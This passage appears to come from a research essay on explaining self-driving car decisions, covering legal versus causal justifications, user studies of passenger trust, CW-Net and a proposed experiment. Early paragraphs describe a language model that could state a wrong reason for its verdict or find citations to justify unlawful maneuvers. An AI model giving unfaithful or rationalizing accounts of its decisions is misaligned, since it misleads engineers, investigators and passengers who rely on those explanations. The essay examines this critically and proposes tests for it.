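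DriveReg can output its labels without detailed reasons, so a label doesn't need the sentence written next to it. A language model might reject the turn because it detected the pedestrian, then write that the oncoming car was the reason. The label would still have stopped the car, but the sentence would give the wrong reason. Researchers could test this as before, by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the label changes. A logical reasoner avoids the problem if the program builds the sentence directly from the proof that produced the verdict.

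Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness when the text is connected more tightly to the driving. An invented fact in the text can cause a crash if the path follows the text, whereas text that doesn't affect the path is harmless but explains little. When the stated reasons are legal ones, a check that can only remove actions is a reasonable compromise. A mistaken citation could make the car wait unnecessarily or fail to stop an unlawful turn, but it couldn't make the planner choose a turn it would otherwise reject as unsafe.

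### A justification need not be a cause

A defender of unfaithful explanations could reply that the law rarely requires people to state causes in this sense. A lawyer might argue that section 21801 entitled a client to turn left because the light was green and the oncoming car was far away. The argument succeeds if those facts are true and the provision applies, even if the client was thinking about something else. Nobody considers the lawyer dishonest for leaving out the client's thoughts.

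For some uses, a legal explanation doesn't have to give the reason that produced the action. A manufacturer answering a notice of noncompliance in California has to show that the maneuver was lawful, and a program that checks the recording afterwards can do that as well as the planner could. Such a program would also work for an engineer searching thousands of simulated drives for violations, or a court deciding whether a car had a duty to yield.

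A legal justification that may not be the reason the car acted isn't enough for an investigator who has to predict what the car will do next, or for an engineer who has to repair a fault. A manufacturer that tells an approval authority that its planner applies traffic law also needs evidence that the planner works that way, such as a test that swaps one rule for another and checks whether the car's action changes.

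The comparison with lawyers is also dangerous, because lawyers are paid to find the best argument for one side. A language model asked to justify a maneuver will probably find something to cite, even for most unlawful ones. Its justifications are useful as evidence only if it also reports when it can't find one. Developers could test this by giving the model recordings of unlawful turns and counting how often it defends them.

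The wording of an explanation should show whether it is only about the law or also about the software. A lawyer can check the statement "Section 21801(a) required the vehicle to wait" against the recording. The recording alone can't confirm that "the vehicle waited because section 21801(a) required it to", because this is also a statement about why the software made the vehicle wait.

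## Explaining decisions to passengers and the public

A passenger who wonders why the car isn't moving can't replay a recording, as lawyers and engineers can, and has only the view from the window and whatever the car's screen or loudspeaker provides. Many researchers expect explanations at such moments to help people accept self-driving vehicles. In their 2021 survey, Omeiza and colleagues suggest that society's acceptance may depend largely on how transparent, trustworthy and law-abiding the vehicles are, and that explanations would help people judge this.

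Developers often assume that explanations help passengers. *Explanation for Trajectory Planning using Multi-modal Large Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Yamazaki, Zhang and colleagues at the carmaker Nissan, 2024) presents a model that explains the car's next maneuver, to ease the anxiety passengers feel when they don't understand what the car is doing. But no passengers took part in the tests, which measured only how closely the model's sentences matched human-written ones. The BLEU-4 score for this match rose from 0.337 to 0.416.

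"Acceptance" covers several decisions. A passenger decides whether to get into the car, a pedestrian decides whether to walk in front of it, and a citizen decides whether to support having such cars in the city. Almost all the experiments concern passengers.

They also measure different things. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues quote Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Comfort is how the person feels during the ride. Understanding means knowing why the car did something and being able to predict what it will do next. Willingness to ride is a choice that may depend as much on price as on any of these. Better understanding can reduce trust, and should if the passenger learns that the car often fails to detect cyclists.

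### Before or after the car acts

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, put 32 people in a simulated self-driving car that needed no help from them. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each. In one drive, the car gave no explanations. In another, a recorded voice explained each action seven seconds in advance, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." In a third, the voice explained each action within a second after it happened. In the fourth, it explained each action in advance and then asked for permission.

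Participants trusted the car most when it explained its actions before taking them. The type of drive accounted for about 13% of the variation in trust ratings, after setting aside differences between people. But when Du and colleagues averaged the ratings for drives with early and late explanations, trust was not significantly higher than without any explanation. None of the conditions significantly changed anxiety or mental workload, although a study of 32 people could easily miss a small effect. Asking for permission didn't help much, and participants rated the car as less intelligent when it asked.

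The drives also included different events. According to the published list, a truck stopped abruptly during the drive with late explanations, while the drive with early explanations included an oversized vehicle and an approaching police car. These events may explain part of the difference in trust.

Du and colleagues also report a higher "preference" for the car that explained itself before acting. They measured preference as the average rating for words such as "intelligent", "reliable" and "efficient", so the result doesn't show that anyone was more willing to ride.

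Four earlier experiments that Du and colleagues reviewed fit the pattern. In three, the explanation came before the action and had at least some benefits. In the fourth, by Körber and colleagues, it came after the car had asked the driver to take over. Drivers felt they understood the system better, but their trust did not rise significantly. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) reports higher trust and acceptance with explanations designed to help drivers make sense of unexpected situations. How an explanation is designed probably matters more than whether one is given.

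### "What" and "why"

In 2015, Koo and colleagues compared messages about what a car was doing, such as "The car is braking", with messages about the reason, such as "Pedestrians ahead". As *To Explain or Not to Explain* summarizes the results, drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings. The drivers still had to do some of the driving, so the safety result doesn't apply to passengers in a driverless taxi.

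*Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving* (2024) made a similar comparison in race-driving lessons. One group heard only where the car should go, such as "to the left edge of the track", another also heard why, and a third heard nothing. These lessons are closer to teaching than to reassuring a passenger. A later paper, *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), cites them as evidence that both kinds of information are useful but that too much overwhelms people.

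Kaufman and colleagues' own experiment tested what happens when the "what" or the "why" is wrong. They showed 232 people simulated drives online. Each person watched nine situations in three versions with identical driving. In the accurate version, the message might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In the second, the reason was wrong, such as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. In the third, the action was wrong as well, such as "merging right" when the car was slowing down. After dropping three situations in which the simulated car had driven badly, the researchers got these averages on scales from 0 to 10, along with the share of answers that favored relying on the car over taking control:

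| | Accurate | Wrong "why" | Wrong "what" and "why" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

A wrong reason made people think the car drove worse, although its driving had not changed. Confidence fell by about another half point when doing what the message described would have caused a crash.

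Everyone in the experiment heard explanations, so it shows that wrong explanations do harm compared with accurate ones, but not that accurate ones are better than none. Two-thirds of the explanations each person heard contained an error, far more than any company would tolerate. Even when the explanations were accurate, participants favored taking control in most of their answers.

### How much detail?

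A detailed explanation gives passengers more chances to notice a mistake. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this in *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) with 39 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. Each took three drives of about four minutes, with spoken explanations. One drive had vague explanations, in which every pedestrian was a "road user" and the car stopped at a red light "because of the traffic sign on my lane". The other two had specific explanations, which named the color of the light and the type of vehicle. Errors, such as calling a car a van, appeared in one of the 22 explanations in one specific drive and in 12 of the 24 in the other. The errors never affected the driving.

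These are the average ratings from 1 to 7, and how often participants pressed a button because they felt confused, anxious or unsafe:

| Explanations | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.3 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.6 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.9 |

Between the two drives with specific explanations, the additional errors lowered the feeling of safety and raised anxiety by about 0.8 standard deviations each, a large effect. Detail on its own made little difference to either. The safety scores of 4.89 and 4.93 are practically the same, and the difference was not significant, although the paper's summary links vague explanations to lower feelings of safety.

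How explanations affect passengers' wish to take control is less clear. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report apparently on the same 39 people, left out the drive with many errors and concluded that specific explanations made passengers want control more than vague ones did. It also concluded that both kinds had positive effects on safety and anxiety, but the experiment couldn't show this because it had no silent drive for comparison.

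The comments show that passengers' comfort and trust can differ. One passenger said the false explanations made them slightly anxious and tempted to take over, but they still felt safe. Another wanted to look at the buildings but couldn't, because they felt they had to check whether the car was making the right decisions.

### The system from MIT and Motional

In September 2026, MIT and the self-driving company Motional publicized CW-Net, a system that displays the concepts a car is using to make its decisions, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The announcement, MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, accompanied a paper in *Nature*. An early version of that paper is *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024).

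CW-Net is a module in the middle of a neural-network planner. It translates the network's internal numbers into a set of concepts. The last part of the planner has to use those concepts to choose a path, so the display shows something the planner used. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labeled scenes and had it imitate the original planner's decisions so that the car would drive as before.

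Motional tested the system in a real car with a safety driver. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Tomov, who co-wrote the paper, describes a car that kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle. No vehicle was there, but the explanation accurately described what the software was doing, so it helped the engineers find the fault.

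In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. In fact, a separate emergency system was braking. When the display showed that the planner wasn't responding to the cyclist, the driver rightly trusted it less and became more careful. The case also contradicts Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, one of the displayed concepts triggered it. That claim can hold only when the planner initiates the braking.

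MIT AeroAstro reports that in online studies using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, the explanations made participants significantly better at predicting what the car would do. The experiments went beyond technical performance to measure understanding, but they did not measure public trust. MIT mentions "appropriate trust" only as a longer-term hope.

The concepts describe the causes of a decision but not its legal basis. For example, "close to cyclist" is true whether the cyclist or the car has priority. A developer could add concepts such as "oncoming vehicle has priority", but would first need training scenes with correct legal labels.

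### Trusting a car that makes mistakes

A fluent explanation might reassure passengers when it shouldn't. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations, which convey no useful information, had positive effects similar to those of real ones. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in a system's explanations and believe the system. In other research they cite, explanations reduced excessive reliance in some cases and increased it in others.

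Omeiza and colleagues' results also suggest how a company could hide a weakness. Passengers were clearly less anxious with vague explanations than with specific ones that were wrong half the time. A manufacturer whose software confused pedestrians with cyclists could therefore calm its passengers by calling both "road users", without improving the software.

Kaufman and colleagues' experiment combined good driving with bad explanations. Its apparent evidence that people are good at noticing errors may not extend to bad driving with good explanations, where overtrust is a danger. The researchers cite one study of that situation, in which explanations did not make up for poor performance. This is somewhat reassuring, though a passenger may not recognize poor performance until something goes wrong.

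Legal errors would probably be harder to notice than those in the experiment. Anyone looking at the road can tell that an explanation is wrong if it describes a pedestrian as a cyclist, but few passengers know that section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code doesn't apply at a junction with signals. An explanation with a wrong citation might even sound more authoritative than a correct one with no citation.

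The harm from trusting a self-driving vehicle too much depends on whether the person may have to drive. An overly trusting passenger in a driverless taxi may choose to ride again, but the same person may stop watching the road in a car that sometimes needs a human driver. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe research linking high trust in automation to lower attention and poorer performance when drivers have to take over.

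### When passengers would rather have silence

Too many explanations can also distract people. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) reports that continuous explanations can overload drivers who still have tasks of their own. It describes a study on real roads in which passengers preferred explanations in risky situations over constant commentary. *To Explain or Not to Explain* found that people wanted explanations for near-crashes and emergencies more than for ordinary driving.

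The evidence that explanations cause overload is weaker for passengers than for drivers. In Du and colleagues' experiment, three short messages per drive did not significantly change mental workload. A car that explained every stop in city traffic would produce many more messages.

What the passenger is doing also matters. *When2Talk* (2026) had 41 people aged 19 to 30 compare immediate messages, delayed messages and silence in virtual reality. The reasons for their preferences included how serious the event was, whether the passenger was busy, and whether the information would still be useful later. They also read meaning into silence, so a car that says nothing after braking hard still leaves an impression.

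Blind passengers can't check a message against the view from the window. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and low-vision participants described trusting strangers as part of daily life, which made a driverless car less alien to some of them. But this trust had limits, and the paper describes timely explanations and consistent behavior as critical to keeping it. A setting for more frequent spoken explanations would suit these passengers better than one default for everyone.

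### Pedestrians and voters

Someone at a crosswalk mainly needs to know whether the car will stop. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested cars that showed pedestrians the message "Pedestrian Detected", sometimes with a percentage for the system's confidence. Pedestrians trusted the car more when it displayed high confidence. By the same measure as in Du and colleagues' experiment, whether the car communicated its confidence accounted for 36% of the variation in trust, and the level of confidence accounted for 31%. In interviews, 12 participants said they would trust a car more if it communicated uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less. One participant said a figure such as 20% made them question the vehicle's actions.

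More trust isn't necessarily good, because a pedestrian who trusts the wrong car can get hurt. A sign reading "You have priority" would be especially risky. Even if it stated the law correctly, the pedestrian might take it as a promise that traffic in the next lane will stop too, much as Kathy Ryan relied on drivers who let her through. Slowing down early is probably clearer. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report that a vehicle's speed and distance influenced cyclists' trust the most.

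The case that explanations will win over citizens is the weakest. None of these experiments asked people whether self-driving cars should be legal in their city. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert argues that user and public acceptance requires both safety and comfort, but that is only an opinion. The experiments' samples also represent voters poorly, with an average age of 27 in Du and colleagues' study and 24 in Kaufman and colleagues'.

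A voter may never ride in a driverless car and has little reason to care why one waited at a light. Accident rates and news of cars passing school buses seem more likely to influence a vote. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite research suggesting that negative coverage of accidents can cause distrust. An explanation after an accident might limit that distrust, or it might draw attention to an alarming mistake.

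### Legal reasons are a separate matter

None of these experiments compared a legal reason with a causal one. Their messages mention a pedestrian, a truck or a red light, but not who has priority, so the results are not evidence that legal explanations increase trust or comfort. "The oncoming car has priority" might reassure a passenger that the car can apply traffic rules, or annoy someone in a hurry who thinks it applies them too strictly.

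Researchers could test this by giving different groups the same simulated left turns with different messages:

| Group | Message while the car waits |
|---|---|
| Silent | None |
| Causal | "Waiting for the oncoming car." |
| Legal | "Waiting. The oncoming car has priority." |
| Legally wrong | "Waiting. Cars turning left must always stop first." |

Passengers would then predict what the car will do in new scenes, such as one where the oncoming car has a red light. If the legal message improves understanding, passengers who received it should more often expect the car to go once it is safe. Responses to the wrong message would show whether passengers notice a legal error and whether the message increases their trust in the car. Asking participants to choose between a driverless taxi and an ordinary one for the trip home would measure willingness to ride better than another rating scale.

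### What to tell the passenger at the left turn

Until such results exist, designers have to rely on the general findings. For an ordinary wait for traffic the passenger can see, a short text on a screen is usually enough, and the passenger can ask for more. Speech makes sense when the car is about to do something unexpected, such as change its route, and the message should come before the action if there is time. When a child runs into the road, the car cannot give seven seconds' notice, so it should brake at once and explain afterwards.

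The law can determine how much detail an explanation includes. Section 21801 requires a turning driver to yield to vehicles, so it doesn't matter whether the oncoming vehicle is a car or a van, and naming the type only adds a chance of error. The color of a traffic light does matter, and the term "traffic sign" would omit it. Reassurance such as "Don't worry", which *To Explain or Not to Explain* offered its participants as an option, is best left out because it sounds the same whether or not the software has made a mistake.

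For the left turn in Los Angeles, a passenger version could be:

> Waiting to turn left: the oncoming car and the pedestrian have priority.

At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, these 12 words take about five seconds to say. The oncoming car arrives in three, so the sentence would be out of date before the voice finished. The full legal explanation would take about 48 seconds. A screen is therefore better for this message, and the text should change to "Waiting for the pedestrian, who has priority" once the car has passed.

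The short version leaves out all three provisions, so a passenger couldn't look up the law. It also omits the green light, which only sighted passengers can see, and the Walk signal and marked crosswalk that support the pedestrian's priority. It doesn't give the oncoming car's distance and speed, or the judgment that the car is close enough to be a hazard. The full version belongs in the record for investigators, and the passenger could open it from the screen.

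If the screen puts a colon between the car's decision to wait and its duties to yield to the oncoming car and the pedestrian, most passengers will read the colon as "because". The screen should display only "The oncoming car and the pedestrian have priority" unless tests have shown that these duties affect the decision to wait.
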